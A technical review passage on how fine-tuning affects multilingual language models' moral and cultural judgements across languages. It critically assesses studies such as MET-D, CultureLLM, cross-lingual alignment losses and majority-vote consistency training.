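Shifting a model's judgements equally in every language doesn't make them more consistent. If training makes approval of some act 20 points more likely in both English and Chinese, the difference between the two stays the same. These political opinions agreed after training largely because they had agreed before it. In the paternity case, the verdicts start out opposed, so training would have to move one language more than the other to make them agree.

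Fine-tuning in one language can also change a model's values in others unintentionally. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes models previously trained to be compassionate. Further fine-tuning on Dolly, an English collection of general helpful answers, lowered their compassion scores in most of the other languages tested. Scores fell from 61.9% to 18.7% in Portuguese and from 60.0% to 17.8% in Vietnamese. Fine-tuning on programming tasks in English did not cause similar drops. The benchmark has only 84 non-English items spread over many languages, so the figures for single languages are rough. Test scores also cannot establish the paper's explanation that helpfulness training overwrites moral representations shared by all the languages.

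Training against abusive language has similar results, but they vary more between languages. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that DPO made models less likely to produce toxic text in languages outside the training data, but in one of its models, mGPT, the effect was smallest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) found that a language's share of the pretraining text predicted successful transfer better than how similarly the model represents sentences in that language and in English. It advises caution about relying on transfer at all. That caution fits the MMRB results, where English training had almost no benefit for Vietnamese.

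Training in English can also improve cultural fit in other languages if the training content comes from several cultures. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had a large Llama model role-play English conversations between characters from various countries, then trained smaller models on the results. They tested the models on 44 World Values Survey questions, each time giving the model the profile of a real respondent. In English, Llama 3.1 8B matched the respondent's answer 39.7% of the time, up from 31.6%. The six multilingual models generally improved in the respondents' own languages as well. Qwen2.5 7B, which showed no gain in English on the study's main measure, still improved in those languages, though its accuracy rose by only 1.4 percentage points.

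The profile described the person the model was to imitate, so this tested whether the model could play a Japanese respondent in Japanese. A Japanese user who only asks for advice doesn't provide such a profile.

One earlier study, *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, 2024), seems to disagree with these findings. It fine-tuned a very small model, mT5, on Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian text and then asked the model survey questions in 13 languages. Between 7% and 43% of the answers changed, but what changed depended mostly on the language of the question. Only 14% of the changes were specific to one training language. Even fine-tuning on the Bible or the Quran changed the answers only slightly more than fine-tuning on Wikipedia did.

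The training material probably explains the contrast. Choenni and colleagues trained their model to fill in missing words in ordinary and religious texts, a task that did not reward one opinion over another. Even before this training, the model's answers correlated poorly with people's. If the model did not strongly favour either answer, almost any further training could change which one it gave. DPO on labelled pairs shifts the model's answers in a definite direction, and the same shift appears in other languages.

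### Which language to train in

English has the most labelled material, and the political experiment shows that preferences learned from English data can transfer to other major European languages without training data in those languages. Fine-tuning only in English is reasonable when all the languages that matter are well represented in pretraining and the labels are meant to apply everywhere, but it is a poor way to close a gap with low-resource languages, since the gap in MMRB grew.

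The evidence for training in the weakest language comes mainly from MMRB, where training in Russian worked nearly as well. Work on other subjects doesn't support a general rule either. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models in eleven languages, one at a time, using reinforcement learning that samples several answers and reinforces the better-scoring ones. Training in Swahili transferred to other languages substantially worse than the rest, but training in Telugu and Bengali, which are also relatively low-resource, did not have this problem.

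The training method may also matter. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) used reasoning problems and two models with 3 billion parameters. It found that non-English data gave better results than English data under reinforcement learning but not under supervised fine-tuning. The results for Indonesian and LLaMA-3-8B may therefore not hold for another low-resource language or another training method.

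Training on a related language is worth trying when the target language has too few labelled texts. In *GRPO Beyond English*, training in French brought a 25.6-point gain on French tasks, and training in Spanish alone came within one percentage point of that. Swahili and Telugu had no such substitute and gained more from data in their own language. Nobody has yet run this comparison on moral cases.

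If the aim is cultural fit, the evidence best supports training in the target language with labels from its speakers. Jinnai's results suggest a cheaper compromise, because Japanese labels kept much of their benefit after translation into English. A developer with a limited budget should therefore pay for local annotators before native text.

To improve consistency across languages, I would first fine-tune in the model's weakest language with reliable labels, then do a separate run in a stronger language, such as Russian, with the same number of examples. Without the second run, we couldn't attribute a narrower gap to the choice of a low-resource language. For both runs, I would keep every translation of a test case out of the training data and report flip rates before and after fine-tuning, which none of these experiments did.

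## Fine-tuning on material from several cultures

When a model is trained in a single language, how much it improves in other languages depends partly on chance. A developer can instead train it in many languages at once, with material meant to reflect the cultures of their speakers. The most direct attempt to do this for moral dilemmas is MET-D, a fine-tuning method that Lee and colleagues published in July 2026 together with the MCLASH benchmark.

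Like MCLASH, MET-D uses described characters whose priorities settle the right answer, so a program can check the model's verdicts.

### How MET-D makes its training examples

1. Qwen3-32B writes the 500 stories per language described earlier, each built on a conflict between values from the World Values Survey and set in one of six fields, such as medicine or journalism.
2. Each story comes with five characters. On the CLASH pattern, two put one side clearly first, two see both sides but lean one way, and one cares about both equally. For that last character the right answer is "ambiguous", and for the others it is yes or no.
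3. The model that is to be trained reads the story and picks the most relevant items from a list of 37 theoretical grounds.
4. The same model reasons from those grounds, in the language of the story, and gives a verdict.
5. A program throws away every answer whose verdict doesn't match the label. It then balances the rest, so that yes, no and ambiguous are equally common and every language has the same number of examples.
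6. The researchers fine-tune the model on what is left.

This is self-distillation, since the reasoning comes from the model and not from a stronger one. The 37 grounds come from philosophy and psychology, and the philosopher Peter Railton, a co-author of the paper, helped choose them. They include utilitarianism, care ethics, stakeholder analysis and "maximin" reasoning (choosing the option with the least harmful outcome). Google Translate produced the list's versions in the other five languages.

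Only one character in five is ambiguous, so balancing limits the training set to 1,500 examples per language. The actual number must be lower, because the language with the fewest correct model answers sets the limit for all six.

A case from the English benchmark illustrates what the filter does and has the same form as the training stories. Patients ask Dr Allworthy, a long-serving physician, about health policy and the candidates in an election. The character judging him wants patients to have political information that affects their health, but also wants doctors to keep professional boundaries. The question is whether this character would find it acceptable for Dr Allworthy to share his opinions. Since the character values both, the answer should be "ambiguous".

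Qwen3-4B picked ten grounds for this case. Before training, it used three of them and answered yes, which the filter would have thrown away. After training, it used eight and answered "ambiguous", which the filter would have kept. But the longer reasoning isn't much better. It goes through rights, virtue and contractarianism one at a time without weighing them against each other, settles on yes, and then answers "ambiguous". Because the filter checks only the verdict, and there are three possible verdicts, it can keep a lucky guess or an answer that contradicts its own reasoning.

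Annotators looked for the same change in 20 cases each in English, Chinese and Hindi. The share of selected grounds that the model used rose from 52% to 61% in English, from 32% to 37% in Chinese and from 42% to 52% in Hindi. Lee and colleagues describe this only as engagement with the grounds and leave the model's weighing of them to future work.

### Scores and gaps

Lee and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For any one answer, such as "ambiguous",

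F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

where a hit is a case in which the model rightly gives that answer, a false alarm is one in which it wrongly gives it, and a miss is one in which it should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all possible answers, here multiplied by 100. Rare answers therefore count as much as common ones. A model that never answered "ambiguous" could be right on 80% of MCLASH, but its macro-F1 would stay below 67.

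The gap in the table is the average macro-F1 for the high-resource languages (English, Spanish and Chinese) minus the average for the low-resource ones (Korean, Hindi and Malay). Hindi is the only low-resource language in the translated MoralExceptQA.

| Test and model | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCLASH, Qwen3-4B | 58.8 | 62.8 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
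| MCLASH, Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 64.0 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| MCLASH, Gemma3-4B | 61.0 | 64.8 | 11.5 | 8.6 |
| MoralExceptQA, Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 68.1 | 10.4 | 11.6 |
| MoralExceptQA, Qwen3-8B | 61.4 | 65.8 | 10.8 | 13.8 |
| MoralExceptQA, Gemma3-4B | 61.3 | 64.4 | 12.7 | 10.7 |

(Gemma's overall scores on MoralExceptQA don't match the paper's own scores by language, which average 61.4 and 65.9. Its gaps do match.)

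Every score went up, and the gap narrowed in four of six cases, though most changes in the gap were small. MoralExceptQA has 148 scenarios, so a change of a point or two in Hindi reflects only a few verdicts. The averages can also hide changes in individual languages. For Qwen3-8B on MCLASH, the gap hardly changed, but the distance between the best and worst languages fell from 30.5 to 25.5 points because Malay gained 12.9 points while Korean lost 2.7.

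The Malay gain was the largest in the study. Before training, Qwen3-8B was right on 90% of the ambiguous cases in Malay but only 33% of the clear-cut ones, which suggests that it was calling far too many cases ambiguous. After training, it was right on 74% of the ambiguous cases and 54% of the clear-cut ones. In Chinese, Qwen3-4B called too few cases ambiguous, recognising only 6% of the ambiguous ones before training and 12% after.

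Gemma's results are the most encouraging. Its accuracy on ambiguous cases ranged from 22% in Chinese to 66% in Malay before fine-tuning, and from 35% in Spanish to 51% in English afterwards. How often it answered "ambiguous" on these cases came to depend less on the language, so its judgements may well have become more consistent.

But all of these are performance gaps. The study does not report how often a model gave the same verdict on the same case in two languages, though its figures give a minimum for how often the verdicts differed. After training, Qwen3-4B was right on 161 of the 345 ambiguous cases in English and 32 of the 264 in Chinese. Even if it was right in English on all 81 cases that have no Chinese version, it was also right in English on 80 of the 264 shared cases. Its Chinese verdict must therefore have been different on at least 48 of the shared cases, or 18%. The same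 calculation gives at least 20% before training. The true rates could be far higher, so these minimums can't show whether disagreement fell, but they do show that a good deal of it remained after training.

### The language of the reasoning

The "before" scores come from an unusual baseline, because Lee and colleagues made every model reason in the language of the question by supplying the first word of its reasoning, such as *Primero* in Spanish. They did this so that users could read and check the reasoning, but it lowered the untrained Qwen3-4B's average score in the five languages other than English by 2.2 points.

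For this model, the paper also gives MCLASH results without forcing, so the gap can be worked out both ways.

| Qwen3-4B on MCLASH | Reasoning in the user's language | High-resource score | Low-resource score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, free | 31% | 64.2 | 57.1 | 7.0 |
| Untrained, forced | 92% | 64.2 | 53.4 | 10.7 |
| MET-D, free | 87% | 67.7 | 56.8 | 10.9 |
| MET-D, forced | 93% | 67.7 | 57.9 | 9.7 |

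Compared with the untrained model reasoning without a forced language, MET-D widened the gap between high- and low-resource languages from 7.0 points to 9.7. The high-resource languages gained 3.5 points and the low-resource ones only 0.8, while Hindi lost almost two. The narrowing reported in the paper is therefore mostly a recovery from the damage that forcing the reasoning language had done to the weaker languages. Without the matching runs, it is unknown whether the same holds for Qwen3-8B and Gemma.

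The paper's headline claim about language is that MET-D raised native-language reasoning by 62 points, but this compares an unforced model with a forced one, and forcing alone accounts for nearly all of the rise. The fair comparison is between the two unforced models, where training raised the share from 31% to 87%. That is still a large effect, and useful for anyone who wants to audit a model's reasons in Korean or Malay. Chinese was the exception, with Qwen3-4B's share falling from 87% to 74% after training.

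### What the grounds and the training each contributed

Without training, Qwen3-4B scored 58.8 on MCLASH whether or not its prompt included the grounds. The trained model scored 61.4 without the grounds and 62.8 with them, so about two-thirds of the four-point gain did not require moral theory in the prompt at test time. The score fell to 61.9 when the trained model also selected the grounds, so MET-D uses the untrained model for that step.

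Another comparison supports the use of characters. Lee and colleagues trained a version on stories without characters. No verdict on these stories could count as right or wrong, so the program had nothing to filter by. This version scored exactly the same on MCLASH as the untrained model. This suggests that the filter matters, although the stories without characters also provided no training in MCLASH's format.

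On MoralExceptQA, which has no characters, most of Qwen3-4B's gain came, by contrast, from the grounds alone. They raised its score from 63.0 to 67.1, and training added one more point. The grounds did not help the other two models, so this result may be specific to Qwen3-4B. On MoCa, the English test, MET-D raised the scores of both Qwen models (by 3.5 and 1.4 points) and lowered Gemma's by 5.1 points. Gemma had become more likely to give a clear yes or no, and its accuracy on MoCa's ambiguous cases fell from 17% to 10%.

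### Do the useful grounds reflect culture?

For each ground, Lee and colleagues compared the trained Qwen3-4B's score with and without that ground in the prompt, using only the cases for which the model had picked it. They then explained the results by culture:

- English gained most from probabilistic moral uncertainty (9.6 points) and first-principles reasoning (9.0), which they link to Enlightenment rationalism.
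- Spanish gained most from relation-based authority (11.8), which they link to *familismo*, the importance of family ties in Latin American culture.
- Korean and Chinese both gained from contractarianism, which they link to Confucian ideas of mutual obligation.
- Grounds concerned with moral uncertainty lowered scores in Korean and Chinese, which they put down to a Confucian preference for a definite moral stance.

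These explanations seem to have been devised after the results were known. The paper presents no prediction made beforehand and no significance test, and its explanations fit poorly with the model's instructions. The instruction for contractarianism is to judge whether all affected parties could accept an action under fair conditions of agreement. That is the social contract of Western political philosophy, and it doesn't mention roles or relationships. The instruction for relation-based authority covers shared commitments and collective endorsement but doesn't mention family. Care ethics, which is concerned with relationships and dependency, would have been the natural prediction for both *familismo* and Confucianism.

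Lee and colleagues also change the type of explanation to suit the result. Hindi benefited from the widest range of grounds, which they attribute to the model's weak knowledge of Hindi rather than to Indian culture. A weakness in the model could explain the results for the other languages just as well.

Chance is another possible explanation. If all 37 grounds were equally useful and each measurement had a standard error of four points, the top ground in any language would still appear to beat the average by about eight points.

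The most serious problem with the cultural account is that the right answers in MCLASH don't depend on culture. A ground raises the score when it helps the model apply the character's priorities, whether or not Koreans tend to think that way. To test the cultural account, the researchers could predict which grounds should help in which language, then test those predictions on all three models with new stories. They would also need labels from Korean or Spanish speakers to show whether a ground brings the model closer to local judgement.

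### Training MET-D on one language at a time

Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on each language separately and tested it on all six. Training in Korean raised the Korean score by 9.8 points, but training in English or Chinese lowered the score in that same language. In MMRB, by contrast, the English and Chinese scores each rose most after training in that same language. This may be because Zhou and colleagues trained their model on correct labels, whereas MET-D trains a model on its own successful answers, from which it may have little left to learn in its strongest languages. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that training in one language reinforces that language's cultural biases.

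The researchers conclude that transfer depends on similarity in language structure rather than culture. Korean and Hindi both put the verb at the end of the sentence, and training on either one raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4, although the two cultures share a Confucian heritage.

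The evidence for this is thin. English, Spanish and Malay also helped each other, which the paper attributes to word order and the Latin alphabet. Chinese has the same basic word order but didn't fit the pattern, which the paper attributes to its script. Yet Korean and Hindi also have different scripts, and for them the paper treats word order as enough. With six languages and two features to choose from, some combination will nearly always fit. The effects are also small. The 2.1 points in Korean correspond to about 33 of 1,585 cases. The finding does count against the cultural account of the grounds, though. If Korean and Chinese reasoning improved for a shared Confucian reason, training in one should have helped the other more than it did.

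### Training on people's survey answers

MET-D takes only the names of values from the World Values Survey. Other researchers have trained models on people's answers to the survey, so that a model learns the views held in a particular country.

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) took 50 of the survey's questions, had GPT-4 reword them and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the average answers from nine cultures. For Arabic they averaged Jordan and Iraq, and for Spanish, Mexico and Argentina. Most of their 59 test sets involve detecting hate speech, insults or spam, so the 8.1% improvement they report is weak evidence about moral verdicts. The closest test of values used 65 open questions on the survey's topics, with Google's Gemini Pro deciding which answers were acceptable. Compared with GPT-3.5, the fine-tuned models gave 14 more acceptable answers in the Arabic, Chinese and Spanish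 tests and 40 more in the Korean one, but 4 fewer in the Turkish one. No Korean person judged the Korean answers. GPT-3.5 also tended to avoid taking sides, so Gemini may have accepted more of the fine-tuned models' answers simply because they were more direct.

Li, Teney and colleagues (2024), in *CulturePark*, started from 4,100 survey items and had GPT-3.5 play both parts in conversations between an English speaker and people from eight other cultures. They used the resulting 41,000 examples to train one model per culture. They then tested the models' values with Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey, which places countries on six scales such as individualism, and measured how far each model's scores were from its country's. A chart in the paper shows the fine-tuned models closer than GPT-4, but the distances partly depend on constants that the researchers chose for the scoring formula.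 The researchers also gave the survey to 24 people who had learned about a culture from either a fine-tuned model or GPT-4. The paper's average distances of 176 for the fine-tuned models and 216 for GPT-4 are based on these people's answers, not the models' own.

*CulFiT* (2025) trains a model on critiques of its mistakes about cultural knowledge, but knowing about cultures is a different skill from judging a dilemma. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) again uses the World Values Survey and compares the full spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers.

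### Country-specific and shared norms

An older experiment is still the clearest illustration of what a model can lose through such training. In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) used GPT-2, an English model with 117 million parameters, small even for 2023. They turned individual survey answers into sentences such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable" and fine-tuned the model on about 82,000 of them from the World Values Survey and, in separate runs, about 25,000 from a Pew survey.

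Ramezani and Xu then measured two correlations. The first was between the model's scores and average opinion on each topic in each country, using combinations of country and topic that were missing from the training data. The second was between the model's scores and ratings of 100 moral statements, with no country named, that 234 English speakers had given in an earlier study. Ramezani and Xu call these "homogeneous norms" and treat them as shared, but about half of the raters lived in North America or Europe, so the ratings don't represent a worldwide consensus.

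| Training data and what was held out | Country opinion before | Country opinion after | "Homogeneous" norms after (0.80 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, random pairs | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| World Values Survey, whole countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| World Values Survey, whole topics | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Pew, random pairs | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Pew, whole countries | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
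| Pew, whole topics | −0.15 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Part of the improvement on country opinion must come from learning how people everywhere rank the topics, which is why the model did so well on countries that were not in the fine-tuning data. The model also learned something about how countries differ, since the correlation between how much they disagree on each topic and how much the model predicted they would rose from 0.58 to 0.89. Its match with the English speakers' ratings fell in all six runs. With only 100 statements, a drop from 0.80 to 0.71 could be partly chance, but some of the drops were much larger, and a fall in every run is hard to attribute to chance alone.

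The trade-off matters because developers usually want both consistency and cultural fit from one model. Its verdicts on political violence should agree in every language, while its verdicts on what adult children owe their parents, for example, may reasonably differ. If training on the second kind of question makes the model less consistent on the first, better cultural fit will come with new flips between languages on questions where the verdict should stay the same. A test of cultural fit alone would show the improvement but miss those flips.

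The two aims may not conflict. Every training sentence named a country and the 100 test statements did not, so GPT-2 may have lost accuracy simply because the statements didn't resemble its recent training data. Fine-tuning on an equal amount of unrelated text would show how much of the loss is ordinary forgetting. Ramezani and Xu also didn't try the obvious remedy of mixing shared norms into the training data. A larger model may achieve both aims. Since everything in the experiment was in English, it can't show whether a multilingual model's verdicts would become less consistent across languages.

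*CultureLLM* provides another hint that cultures can interfere with each other inside a single model. Its combined model, trained on all nine cultures, improved on GPT-3.5 by a little over 4%, about half as much as the separate models did, and again mostly at detecting abuse and spam. Separate models avoid this interference, but their verdicts may diverge even on cases where every culture agrees. A developer who wants a single model could train it on survey answers that always state the country, add cases that people in every country judge alike, and test it on those shared cases in each language before and after training. If the flip rate on them rises, the cultural training has done too much harm to the model's consistency.

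## Training for the same answer in every language

The fine-tuning described so far rewards a model for the right verdict in each language separately, so any agreement between languages is a by-product. Developers can also train for agreement directly. Many of these methods are cheap because they need no labels, only the same question in several languages. But a model that gives the same wrong answer in every language, like Model A earlier, also meets their objective. The published tests mostly use facts, sums and everyday knowledge, and only the oldest study below measured moral judgements.

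### Pulling translations together inside the model

Before it answers, a model turns each sentence into long lists of numbers called internal representations. If a sentence and its translation have nearly the same representations, the model should treat them alike.

*Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) studies moral scores in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. The researchers used XLM-R, an encoder, which produces representations but doesn't write answers. They put good and bad actions into questions such as "Should I [verb]?", found the main direction in which the questions' representations varied, and used each action's position along it as its score. Very bad actions score about −1 and very good ones about 1.

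One study compared two versions of XLM-R. The first version was trained on similar data in all five languages, without paired translations. Its moral scores already correlated across languages, from 0.78 for Arabic and Czech to 0.95 for German and English. Other researchers had made the second version by training XLM-R on parallel sentences to imitate a single-language model. The second version's moral scores agreed much more across languages.

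The Czech scores of the second version were also closer to the ratings of people in an earlier online study, with a correlation of 0.85 against 0.74. But that study had collected no ratings specifically from Czech speakers, so this doesn't show a better fit with Czech opinion. The two versions differed in more than the pairing of sentences, and the test used short phrases. (The models often misread negation, so longer cases would have been a poor test.)

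Newer methods apply the same idea to models that write answers. Middle-layer alignment takes the representation of a sentence, s, from halfway through the model and compares it with that of its translation, t, and those of other sentences in the same batch of training data:

loss = −log( e^cos(s, t) / Σ e^cos(s, b) )

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point the same way, and the sum runs over every candidate b, including t. If the candidates are one translation and one unrelated sentence, both with a similarity of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If the translation's similarity rises to 0.9 and the unrelated sentence's drops to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37. The formula doesn't include the model's verdict, so a model can reach a low loss while its later layers still produce different verdicts in different languages.

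### What alignment does to local answers

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, tested whether such methods remove answers that ought to differ. For each method, they measured knowledge transfer as the change in accuracy on Global MMLU, a multilingual test of academic and professional knowledge, and cultural localisation as the change in accuracy on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different countries. They removed the country's name from the BLEnD questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language.

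They applied four methods to a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic:

- Multilingual instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on translated requests and answers, raised transfer by 0.9 percentage points and lowered localisation by 0.7.
- Middle-layer alignment, alternated with supervised fine-tuning, brought the largest gain in transfer, 2.3 points, but also lowered localisation.
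- Cross-lingual optimisation (CLO), a variant of DPO that prefers an answer in the language of the question to the same answer in another language, raised transfer by 1.9 points and lowered localisation by 3.4, the largest loss.
- English steering, which shifts the representations towards English while the model answers and involves no training, raised transfer by 0.3 points and lowered localisation by 0.6.

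The loss from CLO is surprising because the responses in its preference pairs differ in language, not opinion. It may have occurred because Han and colleagues trained with CLO at ten times the learning rate they used for instruction tuning, so the model's parameters changed in larger steps. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the objective.

The localisation axis also depends on a debatable choice of country for each language. For a question in Arabic, only the Algerian answer counts as correct, and for one in Spanish, only the answer from Spain. A model that stops guessing Algeria when asked in Arabic loses points, though it may have improved for an Egyptian user. Besides becoming more cautious, the trained models chose the American or British option more often as training went on, on questions that had one.

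As a remedy, Han and colleagues tested "Surgical Steering", which shifts the model's internal representation twice while it answers. The first shift, at layer 20 of 48, moves the representation towards English. The second, at layer 28, moves it in the direction that separates questions naming a country from the same questions without the country's name. This improved localisation and reduced the choice of American and British answers by up to four points. It barely changed transfer after middle-layer alignment (61.18% to 61.20%), and the trained models still chose American and British answers more often than the original model did under the same steering. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural knowledge is permanently lost, but they can't establish that from one technique failing to recover it.

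The study did not specifically test moral dilemmas. MMLU, the English test behind Global MMLU, has sections on moral scenarios and moral disputes, but Han and colleagues report only overall accuracy. Any moral questions in Global MMLU would count towards the transfer score, which treats one answer as right in every language, so a loss of local moral judgement would be scored as an improvement.

### Adding a penalty for disagreement

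A more direct method compares the model's answer probabilities in each language and penalises the differences:

loss = task loss + λ × mean of D(Pₐ, P_b) over all pairs of languages

The task loss measures how badly the model fits the labels, and it keeps the model from giving every answer equal probability in every language. Pₐ and P_b are the model's answer probabilities for the same case in languages a and b. With five languages, there are ten such pairs. D is a divergence, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and λ sets the weight of agreement.

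When a case has the same label in every language, the task loss already pushes the verdicts towards agreement, but it conflicts with the consistency penalty when the labels differ because communities differ. Suppose the label is "acceptable" in English and "not acceptable" in Chinese, and the model can adjust each language freely. With λ at 0, training pushes the probability of each label towards 100%. With λ at 1 (and natural logarithms), the loss is lowest when each label has a probability of 78%, and with λ at 5, 58%. The divergence (on a scale from 0 to 1) falls to 0.24 and then to 0.02, yet the verdicts still differ between the languages in every case. The penalty has lowered the model's confidence in both local verdicts without making them agree, so reporting only the divergence would make the training look successful.

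The closest published method is by Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*. Their objective has no task loss. It rewards answers that the original model finds likely in the other language and penalises drift from that model's answers in the same language. Their practical version, direct consistency optimisation (DCO), trains towards the solution of this trade-off, which for English and Chinese is

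new English probability ∝ old English probability × (old Chinese probability)^β

and the same the other way round, with a separate β for Chinese. The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model calls the paternity ultimatum acceptable with a probability of 20% in English and 60% in Chinese. With both βs at 1, "acceptable" gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and "not acceptable" gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, "acceptable" has a probability of 27% in both languages. The shared answer matches the English one because the model was more confident in English, which may only reflect how much English text it was trained on.

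The choice of βs can also determine in advance which language's answers change more. With β at 0.1 for English and 10 for Chinese, the English probability stays at about 21%, while the Chinese probability drops from 60% to almost zero. Liu and colleagues tested these settings on English and Swahili knowledge questions. When they protected English, 19% of the English answers and 54% of the Swahili answers changed, and Swahili accuracy rose by 4.2 points. With equal weights, English accuracy fell by 4.8 points. Higher accuracy is a good reason to protect English on questions of fact, but doing so for moral verdicts would require an argument that the English judgement is better.

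Their main tests covered nine models and 26 languages, with questions on general knowledge, common sense and facts, and they report no separate results for moral verdicts. They measured consistency by how similarly a model ranks the possible answers in different languages. For Qwen2.5-14B, trained on 12 languages together, DCO raised the score by 10.6 points from 68.6. Ordinary DPO on the correct answers raised it by 12.3 points, and DPO followed by DCO raised it by 13.1. A developer who has trustworthy shared labels may therefore gain little from replacing them with an agreement objective.

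The effect also spread beyond the training topic. After DCO on 390 questions about microeconomics, Qwen2.5-14B became about 11 points more consistent on subjects such as anatomy and college mathematics. This is welcome for knowledge, but if moral training spread in the same way, training a model to give the same answer about theft in every language might also remove local differences in its answers about duties to parents. Nobody has tested this, but Liu and colleagues warn that strictly enforcing consistency could erase legitimate cultural variation.

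### Letting the languages vote

Developers can also use preference pairs. They ask the model the same question in several languages, take its most common answer as the preferred one, and use DPO to train the model to prefer that answer in the languages where it answered differently.

In an invented case, a man moves his elderly mother into a care home although she wants to live with him and he has a spare room. The table gives the model's verdicts, before training, on whether this is acceptable, and the view of most speakers.

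| | English | German | Spanish | Hindi | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Most speakers | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Model after training on the vote | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The majority answer is "acceptable", which the model gives in three of the five languages. For the other two, Hindi and Korean, the developer creates training pairs with "acceptable" as the preferred answer and "not acceptable" as the rejected one. If training succeeds, the model's answers agree in all ten language pairs, up from four, but the number of languages in which its answer matches that of most speakers falls from four to two.

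In this example, the speakers would have voted three to two the other way. The model's Spanish verdict follows the English one because much of what it learned about such cases came from English text, so English opinion is in effect counted more than once. The result also depends on which languages the developer includes. If the developer added Bengali and Urdu and the model said no in both, "no" would win four to three for the same case.

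*CALM* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of vote on medical and commonsense questions. The researchers sampled three answers with reasoning in each language and translated the winning answers into the languages of the losing ones. When they used English, Chinese and French, 47% to 58% of the winning answers came from English, compared with the 33% expected from an equal split. Only 21% of the final training pairs in the medical data were in English, so most of the corrections were in Chinese and French.

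CALM raised consistency on the commonsense questions from 57.7% to 61.1% for a Llama model and from 50.5% to 57.3% for a Mistral one. Wang and colleagues intended it for questions whose answers don't depend on culture. They found that the majority answer across languages was right slightly more often than the answer in any single language, which justifies using a majority vote for medical questions. They didn't test moral judgements, and there is no similar reason to think the majority answer about the care home is right. Even on factual questions, the vote can fail when the model is weak in some of the languages. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, CALM lowered the non-English accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by five points.

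*CALM* takes its training target from a vote across all the languages, whereas the English-pivot methods described in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) train a model's answers in other languages towards its English answers. Applied to moral verdicts, these methods would openly impose the English judgement on the other languages.

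Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, applied voting to questions that do depend on culture. Their method, C-3PO, takes the answer chosen by the most languages out of eight, provided that at least two choose it and there is no tie. It also drops some training questions so that languages which rarely lose the vote still receive corrections. On everyday questions from BLEnD with the country removed, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma-2-27B. (Their version of kappa counts every unreadable answer as a disagreement.)

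The United States' share of the winning answers was up to 4.1 points higher than its share of the untrained models' own answers. The trained models did not show the same skew towards the United States, and no country's share of their answers moved by more than 1.2 points. But Llama's accuracy on questions about the eight countries in the training data fell from 69.8% to 62.0%. A softer vote, which weighted each language's answer by its certainty and skipped questions with a close result, brought accuracy back up to 67.9% with no significant change in consistency.

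Resck and colleagues recommend consistency training only where the user's culture has been stated. If the model has been told that the user is British, an answer that changes with the language is plainly a mistake. They did not test moral dilemmas, but the same condition would help with the care home example, because setting the story in Seoul is a better guide to the relevant culture than the language is.

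### Trusting the steadier language

Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, replaced the vote with a comparison between English and one local language. Their method is as follows:

1. Llama 3.1 8B answers a cultural question several times in each language.
2. A second model measures how similar the answers within each language are, and the language with the more similar answers becomes the source.
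3. The most typical answer in that language, translated into the other, becomes the training target.
4. Llama writes a critique of one of its own answers in the weaker language by comparing it with the target, and supervised fine-tuning uses both the critique and the target.

On BLEnD, the average score for questions in English rose from 53.6% to 58.9%. (The paper's text puts the gain at 5.03 points, but its table gives 5.37.) Choosing the source language at random instead of by steadiness gave 55.9%, so steadiness was a useful signal. The average in the local languages rose only from 45.7% to 45.9%, and the already low scores in Amharic, Assamese and Hausa fell by about three points each. The gap between English and the local languages therefore grew from 7.8 points to 13.1. The model got better at answering questions about other countries in English, but the paper doesn't measure how often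 it gives the same answer in English and the local language.

Soegeng and colleagues tested cultural knowledge, not moral verdicts. Steadiness would be a riskier guide to moral verdicts. A model may repeat one verdict in English simply because most of its English training texts took that side. If Korean speakers are divided about the care home and the model's Korean answers vary accordingly, this method would treat the variation as a weakness and train the model to give the English verdict in Korean.

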